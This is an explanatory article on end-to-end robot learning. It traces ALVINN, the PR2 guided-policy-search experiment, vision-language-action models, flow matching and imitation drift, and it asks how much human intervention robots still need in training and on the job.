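# End-to-End Robot Learning and the Reduction of Human Intervention

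## What end-to-end control is and what people do for a robot

In end-to-end robot learning, engineers train a single system, today nearly always a neural network, to turn camera images and other sensor readings into motor commands. The older alternative, still common, is a modular pipeline with separate stages for perception, planning and control, each with a defined input and output. A policy is the function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Training is end to end when one process adjusts the whole path from sensors to motors to improve performance on the final task. Robots need a great deal of human work before they are useful, and often afterwards. Much of the interest in end-to-end learning comes from its proponents' expectation that data will replace a large part of this work.

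### One cup, two controllers

Suppose a robot arm with a camera has to pick up a cup from a table. In a modular pipeline, the perception stage finds the pixels that belong to the cup and estimates the cup's position and orientation in the robot's coordinates, say 40 centimetres ahead and 10 to the left, with the handle pointing right. The planning stage uses that estimate to select a grasp and compute a path that brings the gripper to the handle without hitting the table. The control stage drives the motors to follow that path, comparing the measured joint angles with the planned ones many times a second and correcting the difference. The data passed between stages is small and readable, so an engineer who sees the gripper miss the cup can look up the estimated position, find that it was three centimetres off because the cup is glass, and repair the perception stage.

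An end-to-end policy has no such stopping points. The image and the joint readings enter the network and motor commands come out. Somewhere inside, the network must carry something equivalent to the cup's position, or the arm would never get there, but no engineer specified it and no log file contains it. As the hand approaches, the camera delivers a new image and the network computes new commands, over and over until the cup is off the table. If someone nudges the cup halfway through, the next image differs and so do the next commands. (A pipeline can manage this too, by running its stages again.)

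### What goes in and what comes out

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of the actions A given the observation o at time t. The observation holds images from one or more cameras, an instruction in words, and readings from the robot's joints. An action is a list of numbers, roughly one for each thing the robot can move. Sergey Levine, a professor at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026) that his company's model always outputs a list of the same length, about 38 numbers, which is enough for the most complicated robot it has controlled. For a simpler robot, zeros fill the remaining places.

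The control rate is the number of commands a robot receives per second, measured in hertz. A robot needs commands at tens of hertz to move smoothly, but large networks produce them more slowly. Kadam and Parsa give 1 to 3 Hz for the largest version of RT-2, a Google model from 2023, and about 6 Hz for the open model OpenVLA. The common remedy is for the network to output a sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk, which the robot then works through. Physical Intelligence's 2024 model π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk and can drive a robot at up to 50 Hz. However, a robot that carries out a whole chunk does not react to anything the camera picks up during that time, which is half a second for a chunk of 25 actions at 50 Hz.

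It also matters what the numbers in an action mean. A joint-position command gives an angle for each joint, and a conventional controller works out how hard the motors must push to reach it. A torque command gives the turning force directly. For the cup, a position command amounts to "close the fingers to five centimetres" and a torque command to "squeeze this hard". If the cup is six centimetres wide, the position command leaves the low-level controller pushing against the china until some limit stops it. A policy that outputs positions therefore still relies on classical engineering, and "end to end" is in practice a matter of degree. The policy in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2016) outputs torques. Many later systems output higher-level commands. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, for example, outputs movements of the hand relative to its present position,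 according to Kadam and Parsa.

### A van that steered from pictures

End-to-end control is much older than the current models. In 1989, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one value indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous camera image. These 1,217 values fed 29 hidden units, which fed a row of 45 outputs ranging from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction of the most active output.

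Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial road pictures, each paired with the correct steering direction. On new artificial pictures it came within two units of the right answer about 90% of the time, and on the real van it followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing system at the same university drove that path about as accurately at twice the speed, on a faster computer. ALVINN was therefore no better at driving, but training it took half an hour, while the conventional systems needed many months of tuning. Nobody told the network what a road looks like. Pomerleau wrote that "the data, not the programmer" determined which features of the image mattered. When all the training roads had the same width, the network's hidden units became detectors for whole roads; when the widths varied, a typical unit responded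 to a single road edge.

That comparison slightly favors the network, because someone had to write a realistic generator of road pictures before the half hour began. Pomerleau also acknowledged that the examples must include recoveries, because a network that sees only accurate driving never learns how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake. At a fork, ALVINN could swing between the two branches, since both were correct.

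### Examples, practice and borrowed knowledge

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) trained the network on examples from a human driver instead of artificial pictures, which cut the training time to under five minutes. This is imitation learning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, or recorded examples of a person performing the task. For a robot arm, the person usually demonstrates by teleoperation, steering the arm with a pair of handles or a second arm. Most robot learning systems still rely chiefly on demonstrations, as Levine acknowledged in *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, a 2026 conference talk.

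Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a robot with scores instead of demonstrations. The robot makes an attempt, a numerical reward records the outcome (1 if the cup left the table, 0 if it did not), and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to steer the robot, and its policy can in principle become faster or more reliable than any demonstrator. Levine told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a September 2025 interview, that he would ideally gather data this way because the robot can then act by itself. The difficulty is that the robot can do damage before its policy improves. In a 2023 interview with Imbue, Levine predicted that a robot left to practise in a home with plain RL would wave its arm around and break the window, then the dishes, then itself.

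A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a kind of policy that developers train by imitation, by RL, or by one after the other. It starts from a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text that can describe a picture or answer questions about it, and it outputs robot actions. RT-2 introduced the term. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2's appearance in July 2023 to that of GPT-3, the language model that first handled many tasks without separate training for each. A VLA is attractive for the cup task because web pictures show far more kinds of cup than any robotics laboratory owns. Researchers call it transfer when a policy succeeds with objects, places, tasks or robots that were not in its training data, and what a VLA has learned from the web is supposed to help with this.

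### The work people do for a robot

All of these methods leave people with work to do. For the cup robot it would look like this:

- Engineers write, connect and tune the software. In a pipeline that means the detector, the planner and the controller, often again for each new site. With a learned policy the code on the robot is much shorter, but Levine conceded in Peterman's *Sergey Levine*, a 2026 interview, that a lot of work goes into curating and labelling the data.
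- Operators demonstrate the task. The people behind π0's training data sat at teleoperation rigs, as TWIML AI's *π0* (2025) notes.
- Someone resets the scene, putting the cup back on the table so that the robot can try again. Engineers can script this, but Stanford AI Lab researchers found such scripts brittle, and a reset can be as hard as the task. To practise opening a door, a robot needs somebody to close it.
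- Someone judges whether the attempt succeeded. This is harder than it sounds. Levine described to Automated a kitchen robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away. A score that counted plates in the rack would have passed it.
- Someone corrects mistakes, either by taking over the controls or, with a sufficiently capable policy, by saying what the robot should have done.
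- Someone supervises the robot at work, on site or over a video link, with the power to step in.

In robot learning, an intervention is any action a person takes during a run to correct, rescue, reset or take over from the robot. Supervision is broader because it includes watching the robot, so a person can work a full eight-hour shift as a supervisor without making any interventions.

### Help in training and help on the job

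Help in training is the labour that goes into producing a policy: the demonstrations, the resets between practice attempts and the scoring. Help on the job is what people do while the robot performs work that somebody wants done, such as watching it, freeing it when it gets stuck, steering it remotely or telling it what to do next. The two can overlap, since a correction made in a customer's warehouse can also be used in the next round of training. Developers pay for help in training once and can spread the cost over every robot that runs the policy, whereas help on the job adds to the cost of each hour of operation.

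Kadam and Parsa report about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0, most of it teleoperated. If a single robot then worked 2,000 hours, people would have spent about five hours steering for each hour of its work. If a thousand robots each worked that long, the steering time would fall to about 18 seconds per hour of work.

A robot that works alone may still have needed a lot of human help during training. Reducing the help it needs during operation can require more help in training, and vice versa. Recent training sets have grown. LingBot-VLA, from January 2026, used about 20,000 hours of teleoperation, and its developers reported steady gains as they went from 3,000 hours to 20,000. A company can also do the opposite, deploying a half-trained policy early and paying remote operators to catch its failures.

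Demonstration videos tend to obscure how much a person is directing the robot. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence had a robot make espresso for 13 hours. It sometimes spilled coffee grounds, fetched a cloth and wiped them up. Levine told Peterman that a person updated the robot's instructions about every five minutes and gave the command to clean the machine. That comes to about 150 instructions over the 13 hours. The robot controlled its own movements, but a person made most of the decisions about what it did next. The company is now trying to train a higher-level policy to issue those commands, so that people would help during training instead of while the robot works.

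### Data in place of engineering hours

Levine is among the most persistent advocates of the approach, and he has a commercial interest in it because he runs a company. In TWIML AI's *The Robots are Coming*, he complains that in conventional robotics "each robotic application is just an enormous amount of work" and that whoever wants a new one has to found a company or a laboratory around it. He proposes a general model that anyone can load onto a new machine, where it makes a respectable first attempt and then improves with use. Deployed robots gather experience, which improves the model, and a better model makes more deployments worthwhile. Engineers still design the learning system, but performance on a given task should grow with data and practice rather than with the hours they spend on that task.

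Levine's best example is a list of chores that Benjie Holson, a former colleague, published in autumn 2025 as hard for robots, including washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence managed almost all of them with its existing model and a little extra data. "All the work was actually done by the people collecting the data", Levine told Automated. This is the company's account of its own model, but if it is accurate, it supports half of the promise. Demonstration hours replaced the engineering hours, and those are human hours too, though they are cheaper and easier to find.

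The other half, improvement through practice, had less evidence behind it in 2026. When Peterman asked for a roadmap, Levine said one milestone still to come was a robot that goes into a setting it was not trained for, does passably, and improves by itself to a useful level without stalling at around 50%. He said getting from 95% to 100% is "not yet a solved problem". He also observed that a chatbot is useful even when its user has to keep rephrasing the request, while a robot yields its full value only when nobody has to rephrase anything. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*, written in autumn 2026 from outside the industry, describes the capabilities of robot AI as still very limited, though open to rapid change. Levine's own dates have at least stayed around 2030. A 2021 essay in his newsletter, *Learning and Control*, opened with a reader who buys a general-purpose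 home robot in 2030, and four years later he gave Patel a median estimate of five years for a robot that can run a household alone.

The division of labour is already shifting. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service, described in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), that lets customers upload recordings of their own task, adapt the shared model on the company's computers and run it on their own robots over a network connection. 中村 (2026) writes in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, a column for the Japanese site WirelessWire News, that customers still have to connect and adjust the robot, test it on site, deal with its failures and work out which demonstrations to record next. If a laundry robot keeps failing to pick up the clothes, for instance, they may need to record more of the grasp.

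## Choosing what to learn end to end and what to engineer

Before anyone records a demonstration, a robot's builders have to decide which parts of its controller to learn from data and which to write by hand, and whether to train the learned parts together or separately. These are separate decisions, though people tend to conflate them. A controller with learned vision and control stages is still a modular pipeline if those stages were never trained together.

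The 2016 experiment by Levine and colleagues concerns the second decision. To test whether a robot does better when its perception and control are trained together, they varied how the network's vision layers learned and kept the robot and tasks the same.

### The robot and the network

The policy controlled one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. A fixed camera supplied 240 by 240 pixel colour images. Twenty times a second, the network took in the current image and the arm's joint angles, hand position and velocities, and output seven torques, one per joint.

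The network was small, with about 92,000 parameters, about 86,000 of them in three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The last of these layers produced 32 maps, each recording how strongly one visual feature responded at each point. The network then reduced each map to a single position by converting its responses a into weights that add up to one, s = eᵃ / Σeᵃ, and taking the weighted average of the points' coordinates. The motor layers received these 32 pairs of coordinates and the state of the arm. This input was nearly as compact as the data passed between the stages of a pipeline, but the network learned which 32 features to locate during training.

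The four tasks were hanging a coat hanger on a rack, pushing a block into a shape-sorting cube, hooking the claw of a toy hammer under a plastic nail, and screwing a cap onto a bottle. The target's position varied by 10 to 20 cm in each direction, and many of the tasks required accuracy to within a few millimetres.

### Guided policy search

Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train such a policy on a real arm. According to Levine and colleagues, the methods of the time that worked without a model of the robot's physics struggled with more than about 100 parameters. Guided policy search leaves the trial and error to much simpler controllers and has the network copy them. For the bottle task it works like this:

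1. The robot attempts the task from each of nine bottle positions. Each position has its own controller, which knows the full state x, including where the bottle is, and computes torques by a linear rule, uₜ = Kₜxₜ + kₜ, plus random noise. K and k differ at every time step.
2. From the recorded trials, the algorithm estimates how torques change the state near the path that the arm took. This model is linear too, so it needs few trials.
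3. The algorithm uses the model to compute a controller with a lower cost, which is mainly the distance between the hand and its target. It limits how far the new controller may depart from the old one, because the model is only good close to the data.
4. The network learns to output the controllers' torques from the camera image and the arm's own readings. It never receives the bottle's position.
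5. Where the network and a controller disagree, a penalty pushes them towards each other. After several rounds of steps 3 to 5, the robot runs the new controllers and gathers fresh trials.

The method minimises the expected cost E[ℓ(τ)] of the controllers' trajectories τ, subject to p(uₜ | xₜ) = π(uₜ | xₜ), which requires the controllers p and the policy π to give each action uₜ the same probability in state xₜ.

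A controller given the bottle's exact position may find a motion that no network could reproduce from pictures, and the penalty discourages such motions. The penalty also shifts the training data towards the states the network will itself reach, including those its mistakes lead to. ALVINN had no such mechanism, so its training data showed only accurate driving unless someone added recoveries. Because only the simple controllers move the arm during training, a half-trained network cannot swing it into the table.

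Before the joint training, the vision layers learned to predict the target's position from 1,000 images, starting with first-layer filters taken from a network trained on web photographs. The simple controllers trained for 15 rounds without the network. Then the motor layers trained alone, and finally the whole network trained together. When the researchers skipped straight to the last stage, errors from the untrained motor layers wiped out what the vision layers had learned. Training took three to four hours per task, of which the robot spent about 15 minutes executing trials, 156 for the hanger and 288 for the bottle.

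### What joint training added

Levine and colleagues compared their policy with two others whose vision layers learned to locate the target and then stayed fixed. One passed its feature points to the motor layers, while the other passed only the target's estimated position, as a conventional pipeline would. Each cell below gives the success rates in percent for positions seen in training, new positions (and, with the hammer, new grasps), and scenes with visual distractors.

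| Task | Joint training | Fixed vision, feature points | Fixed vision, estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100 / 100 / 100 | 88.9 / 87.5 / 83.3 | 55.6 / 58.3 / 66.7 |
| Shape cube | 96.3 / 91.7 / 87.5 | 70.4 / 83.3 / 40 | 0 / 0 / not tested |
| Toy hammer | 91.1 / 86.7 / 78.3 | 62.2 / 75.0 / 53.3 | 8.9 / 18.3 / not tested |
| Bottle cap | 88.9 / 83.3 / 62.5 | 55.6 / 58.3 / 27.5 | not reported |

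Joint training did better in every comparison, but the samples are small. For the bottle at new positions, 83.3% against 58.3% means ten successes against seven, out of twelve. The position estimator was also off by about 1.3 cm on average, which is far too inaccurate for a task with millimetre tolerances. A better estimator would have made a stronger baseline. Levine and colleagues reply that millimetre accuracy is hard to get even with calibrated cameras, and that the PR2 was known to misplace its hand by about 2 cm relative to the camera.

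Most of the improvement came before any joint training. At familiar positions, replacing the position estimate with the feature points raised success on the cube from 0 to 70.4%, and joint training added another 26 percentage points. For the three tasks with complete figures, the wider interface accounts for 65 to 75% of the total gain. Joint training seems to have mattered most with visual clutter, where it more than doubled the success rates on the cube and the bottle.

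### What people still did

The controllers in step 1 needed the full state, so the researchers had to set up each task so that the position of every object was known. Usually the PR2's left arm held the target and moved it through known positions, which also handled most resets. A person moved the coat rack by hand. Someone wrapped the left arm in cloth because the network might otherwise have learned to look for the arm instead of the bottle. The researchers also wrote a cost function for each task, specified where the hand should end up, and designed a cautious first controller to avoid dangerous movements. A cap counted as screwed on if it did not come off when pulled, which a person presumably had to check.

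The policy needed this help only during training, not at test time, and the amount was modest when the scene was fixed in place. Levine and colleagues expected to need motion capture or something like it for objects that move freely. The trained policies also did badly when the background changed drastically or when clutter touched or covered the target.

### What an interface loses and what it allows

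The table supports joint training. A hand-designed interface passes on only the information its designer chose, here an object's position. If that position is wrong, the later stages cannot recover. Joint training sends errors from the end of the task back to the vision layers, which learn to extract the information the motor layers use. In the bottle task, the network trained only to estimate position tracked points along the bottle's right edge, while the jointly trained one tracked both sides and a point on the cap. The motor layers can also adapt, for example by choosing movements that tolerate small visual errors.

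An interface between stages also lets engineers trace a failure to one stage, as with the glass cup, and test each stage in advance against its own specification. With a single network, the usual remedy is more data and another training run, which may change behaviour that was fine before. In a debate reported in MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT said of purely learned systems: "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't."

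The remaining argument for modules, that they may need less data, is the most technical and the one people most often overstate.

### Counting examples for rare failures

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) made the argument about self-driving cars in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Both worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company whose product was built in modules. Let ε be the highest acceptable failure probability. A system that fails with probability 2ε takes an average of 1/(2ε) examples to produce its first failure. With far fewer examples, testers cannot tell it from a system that fails half as often. So the number of examples needed just to check an end-to-end system grows in proportion to 1/ε, and training it probably takes many more.

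Now split a failure into events that must all occur for harm to follow. A car hits another only if its detector misses the vehicle (z₁) and the vehicle is in a dangerous position (z₂). Suppose that the detector is no worse on vehicles in dangerous positions than on vehicles in general, which is plausible, since those are close and easy to see. Then the probability of the collision is at most P(z₁) × P(z₂), and engineers can measure the two separately. For T events, each only approximately independent of those before it, the bound is

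P(failure) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T),

where c says how much more likely one event becomes once the others have happened. With three events of probability one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's own formula, some 23 million examples without a single failure would establish each of the three factors with 99% confidence overall. Checking the combined rate directly would take something like 10¹⁸.

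That is an enormous saving, but it rests on assumptions that often fail for a robot arm. Multiplying the probabilities works only if a failure requires *all* the events. In the cup pipeline from the previous section, the stages run in series and a mistake in any of them drops the cup, so their failure probabilities add up. The independence assumption fails just as easily. If a glass cup fools both the camera and the depth sensor, c is huge and the second sensor does almost nothing to prevent failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the probability of the car failing although every module worked is close to zero, and give a bursting tyre as the example. Failures of the interface itself, such as an object that fits none of the detector's categories, also belong in this group, and measuring them requires testing the whole system again.

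### Whether pretraining answers the objection

Large-scale pretraining came to robots after this paper. It reduces the number of robot examples a policy needs to learn, but it doesn't change the bound on checking, which applies to any finished system however it was trained. A VLA pretrained on web data still needs on the order of 1/ε trials to show that it fails less often than ε. Those trials take a day or two for a failure rate of one in a hundred, but they are infeasible for most laboratories at one in ten million, so the case for independent checks still holds at such low rates.

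The objection in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) is about learning itself, and pretraining helps more here. Glasmachers stacked small networks, each of which only had to pass a number from 1 to 10 through a bottleneck of four units. One module learned this easily. Each additional module multiplied the training time by about ten, and with five modules, eight of ten runs reached the limit of a billion gradient computations without solving the task. When he added these modules on top of a working recogniser of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from about 99.3% to slightly under 99% with one module, and with four, the system did not learn at all.

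He also tested a planning task, which is closer to robotics. A simulated robot had to plan five moves across a small grid, using one module that learned how the world responds to moves and another that chose them. Training the two modules together succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot settled into turning on the spot because that avoided penalties, so it never saw the parts of the grid that would have improved its model of the world. Training the world model first and then the module that chose moves solved the problem.

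Glasmachers calls these examples "somewhat contrived", but his advice resembles what Levine and colleagues had already done when they trained the vision layers, the simple controllers and the motor layers separately before joining them. A VLA follows the same order, since its vision-language model is trained before robot training begins. In one of Glasmachers's control experiments, however, the stack with four untrained modules on top still failed when the digit recogniser started with well-tuned filters. Pretraining one end of a long chain is apparently not enough if everything after it starts out random.

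Later theory suggests that the number of extra examples needed to learn end to end varies a lot from problem to problem. This theory is only a guide for robotics, because it concerns models that produce an answer in a sequence of steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when the training data show every intermediate step, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps, under a standard condition on how complex a single step can be. When the data show only final answers, the number grows at most linearly. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) restates an earlier result that some problems force this linear growth on any end-to-end learner. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) gives an opposite case, where a single step takes many examples to learn but two steps in a row always give the same result,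 so there is nothing to learn end to end. A rough physical parallel is a suction cup that holds a parcel wherever it lands, so that labelling the parcel's exact orientation would waste effort.

### Goldberg, Brooks and their opponents

In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) accepts that large end-to-end models will eventually surpass engineered ones, and asks when. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset he knew of amounted to about one year. To close this gap, he proposes combining learned parts with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning motion planning, geometry, filters and feedback controllers. This would make robots reliable enough to sell, and they would then produce the missing data as they work. His example is Ambi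 Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines have sorted over 100 million parcels. The machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person steps in.

The 100,000-year estimate is best read as a warning about scale. It assumes that a robot needs as much robot data as a language model needs text, and that data collection never speeds up. Web pretraining weakens the first assumption, and the growth of teleoperation data since the estimate was made weakens the second. The engineering advice still applies if the gap is smaller, because robots must be good enough to sell before they can collect data from customers.

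Goldberg moderated the debate in which Kaelbling spoke, at a robotics conference in May 2025. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate as *Data will solve robotics and automation* in the same month as his editorial. In the debate, Daniela Rus of MIT argued that first-principles solutions are elegant where they exist, but that no such model captures laundry folding or safe work beside a person. Her colleague Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that cores and slices apples. As its training data grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers previously had to program. This is good evidence that data can replace some hand-written code, though it does not show how often the robot still fails. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech took a middle position, citing robots trained on raw data that had trouble with cases a physics-based model could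 have predicted, and even Tedrake expected to need both data and physics-based models.

That September, Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist who now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, challenged the idea on different grounds. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* criticises the plan to teach humanoids manual skills from videos of people. Brooks argues that the famous successes of end-to-end learning were never quite end to end. Speech recognisers receive sound that engineers have already cut into short frames and split into frequency bands, image networks have convolution built in, and language models receive text already split into tokens. These front ends grew out of long experience with recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing. Nobody has comparable experience with touch, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He cites a Swedish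 laboratory's films of a woman who takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds, but needs four times as long when her fingertips are numbed.

The PR2 experiment supports Brooks's point about front ends. When Levine and colleagues replaced their hand-designed conversion of maps into points with a fully connected layer, the error in locating an object rose from 1.3 to 4.75 cm. The film shows that touch makes a fine task much faster, but the woman still lit the match. Brooks also cited Holson's list of chores as evidence of how far robots had to go. Physical Intelligence's later results weaken that example, though perhaps not his general claim about human-level hands.

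Brooks's last point is that people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas a policy only reacts to the present moment. If he is right, a system needs to learn plans as well as reactions. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Scientific American reports this estimate alongside the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved.

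### How current systems mix the two

Figure, one of the companies that Brooks criticised, has since added touch sensing. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid controller with three layers. System 2 works slowly. It interprets the scene and an instruction such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", then passes a goal to System 1 as a set of numbers. System 1 combines that goal with head and palm camera images, fingertip touch readings and joint positions, and outputs target angles for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns these targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright.

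Figure calls this a single neural system. By the definition used here, it is a pipeline of learned parts, at least at the bottom, because engineers trained System 0 separately, in simulation, to imitate recorded human motion, and a readable list of joint targets connects it to the layer above. The company's most quoted number, 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ replaced, applies only to System 0, a network of 10 million parameters. The number excludes any code engineers wrote to simulate and train that network.

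In Figure's video, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help. Other clips show it picking a single pill out of a box and pushing exactly 5 ml from a syringe, with fingertips that can detect three grams. Brooks said touch was essential for tasks like these, and Figure evidently now agrees. The company gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many attempts each clip took.

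Flexion, a Swiss start-up founded by former Nvidia researchers, divides the work more explicitly. According to TechSpot, it teaches robots basic physical skills and has a higher-level AI system choose among them. The Robot Report described an earlier version that used a language model to break up the task, a VLA for motion and a whole-body controller with a library of skills. In the newer Reflect v1.0, according to eWeek's *Flexion Reflect v1.0 Shows Why Humanoid Robot Software Matters*, a vision-language model tracks progress, picks the next tool and replans when something goes wrong, while a VLA and skills trained by RL produce the movements. In the company's demonstration, a humanoid went through doors and used stairs and an elevator to fetch a parcel, then unpacked it and put the contents in a drawer, all without an operator controlling it, Flexion reports. The company calls the product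 an "end-to-end autonomy stack", meaning that the software covers the whole errand, not that it was trained in a single process.

In the TWIML AI Podcast's *Intelligent Robots in 2026*, Flexion's chief executive, Nikita Rudin, defended separating locomotion, planning and scene understanding as a pragmatic choice. A robot that completes each step of a ten-step errand 95% of the time finishes about 60% of errands. If a planner notices each failure and the robot can retry once with the same odds, it finishes about 97.5%. Separating skills helps because the boundaries between them are natural places for such checks. The gain disappears if the planner misjudges the outcome or if the first failure causes damage that a retry can't undo. Rudin himself calls long-horizon autonomy a still unsolved engineering problem.

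### A guide to the choice

| If the task has this property | it favours | because |
|---|---|---|
| Success depends on details that are hard to specify, such as the folds of a cloth or a tight fit | joint training | a hand-made interface discards those details |
| A short description is enough, such as the position of a box for a suction cup | modules | the interface loses little and engineers can read it |
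| Physics describes the motion well, as with an arm moving through free space | an engineered controller | it needs no training data and its behaviour is predictable |
| Labels for intermediate results are cheap | separately trained modules | each stage can learn from fewer examples |
| The job takes minutes and has steps that the robot can check | learned skills under a planner | the robot can retry a failed step |
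| Cameras, grippers or sites change often | modules | engineers can replace one stage and keep the rest |
| Failures must be extremely rare | an independent check on the policy | harm then requires two failures, if they are truly independent |

Most jobs have properties from several rows. A laundry robot needs joint training to handle the cloth, can use a conventional planner to move its arm between basket and table, and needs a separate limit on force if children live in the house. For the learned parts, the PR2 results suggest starting with pretrained vision and passing the motor layers plenty of visual information instead of a single estimate, since most of the gain came from there. They suggest training the parts together once each is competent. If the robot still misses the glass cup after that, the engineers can rule out an interface too narrow to carry the cup's position.

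## Training a first policy from demonstrations and simulation

Robots learn little from practice until they succeed at least some of the time, so builders need a first policy before practice begins. Most train it on demonstrations. Others train it in simulation, which requires few or no human demonstrations but a lot of engineering.

### The recipe for a VLA

Developers of vision-language-action models broadly agree on the order of work. They collect demonstrations, start from a pretrained vision-language model, train it on data from many robots at once, and then fine-tune it on the task. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for LingBot-VLA, which was trained on 20,000 hours of teleoperation. Operators steered nine kinds of two-armed robot, some using virtual-reality equipment and others using a second pair of arms whose joints matched the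 robot's. Annotators cut the recordings into clips of one basic action each and removed the motionless stretches at either end. A vision-language model then wrote an instruction for each clip.

The developers next attach a new network, usually called an action expert, to a trained vision-language model. The expert's weights start out random, and its early errors can damage what the vision-language model has learned, much as the untrained motor layers of the PR2 policy wiped out what its vision layers had learned. One remedy, which Kadam and Parsa call knowledge insulation, blocks the expert's error signal from reaching the vision-language model. That model learns instead from actions written as discrete symbols, like words.

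Researchers disagree about whether such symbols help. Lin, Arora and colleagues found no significant benefit from them in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, presented at a robotics conference in 2026. One popular kind made their policies worse at unseen tasks, though they suspect it might help with far more robot data. Their experiments do support the worry behind insulation, since training on robot data alone weakened the model's ability to understand images and language. Mixing in picture-and-text exercises preserved that ability.

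Training on many robots requires a common format for actions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, represents each arm action as a movement relative to the hand's current pose, with axes that point the same way on every robot. Moving forward therefore produces similar numbers on any arm. If a robot lacks a joint, the training loss leaves out the number for that joint.

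Fine-tuning takes much less data. For each of 100 test tasks, Wu and colleagues had operators record 150 demonstrations per type of robot, with the objects in different positions each time. They kept the 130 best, and reviewers then checked the recordings from several camera angles.

### Flow matching

Demonstrators often do different things in the same situation. If half of them reach around an obstacle to the left and half to the right, a network trained to minimise its squared error will output the average, which sends the robot straight into the obstacle. ALVINN had a related problem at forks in the road. Most leading VLAs now avoid this averaging with flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a plausible action chunk in a few small steps.

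To make a training example, the developers take a demonstrated chunk A (50 future actions, say) and a list z of random numbers of the same size. They pick a number τ between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)z

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The straight line from one to the other has the direction A − z. The network v_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable weights, receives the mixture, the observation o and the value of τ, and training pushes its output towards that direction:

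L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(A_τ, o, τ) − (A − z)‖²

Here L is the loss, E is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of τ, and the double bars give the length of the difference, which is squared. The robot has no demonstration to aim for when it runs, so the computer draws fresh noise and moves it in the direction the network outputs until τ reaches 1. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* does this in five steps of 0.2.

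The obstacle example shows why this works. Let −10 stand for passing on the left and +10 for passing on the right, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1. A perfectly trained network turns a starting value of 0.3 into 0.24, then 1.8, 4.5, 7.3 and finally 10. If the starting value is −0.3, the result is −10. The starting noise determines the side, so the hand never heads for the middle.

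### A slow model and fast motors

The vision-language model, the part of a VLA that needs the most computation, runs only once per chunk. The action expert reuses its stored results for all five steps and is much smaller. In the middle-sized version of Xiaomi's model, it has about 600 million of the roughly 5 billion parameters. In π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0, a chunk holds 50 actions and lasts one second.

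The robot can keep executing the old chunk while the computer works on the next. At 50 Hz, a robot running π0 executes about four actions in that time, so it has to start the new chunk at roughly the fifth action. If the two chunks differ at that point, the arm jerks.

Developers can shorten the time a robot acts on an old image by discarding the last actions in each predicted chunk. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a humanoid policy that predicts 16 actions at 10 Hz and executes the first eight, so the robot acts on a new image every 0.8 seconds. A separate 50 Hz walking controller keeps the robot upright between images.

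### Why imitation drifts

Pomerleau's van needed examples of recovery because its steering errors led to views that never occurred during accurate driving. A robot arm has the same problem. Once the hand is two centimetres off course, the next action is more likely to be wrong too.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, a wrong step costs 1, and the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε per step, measured on situations the expert gets into. Assume the worst, that after its first mistake the policy never recovers. A first mistake at step t then spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps, and the probability that it happens at that step is at most ε. The expected cost is therefore no more than

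ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. Their bound is about twice this:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

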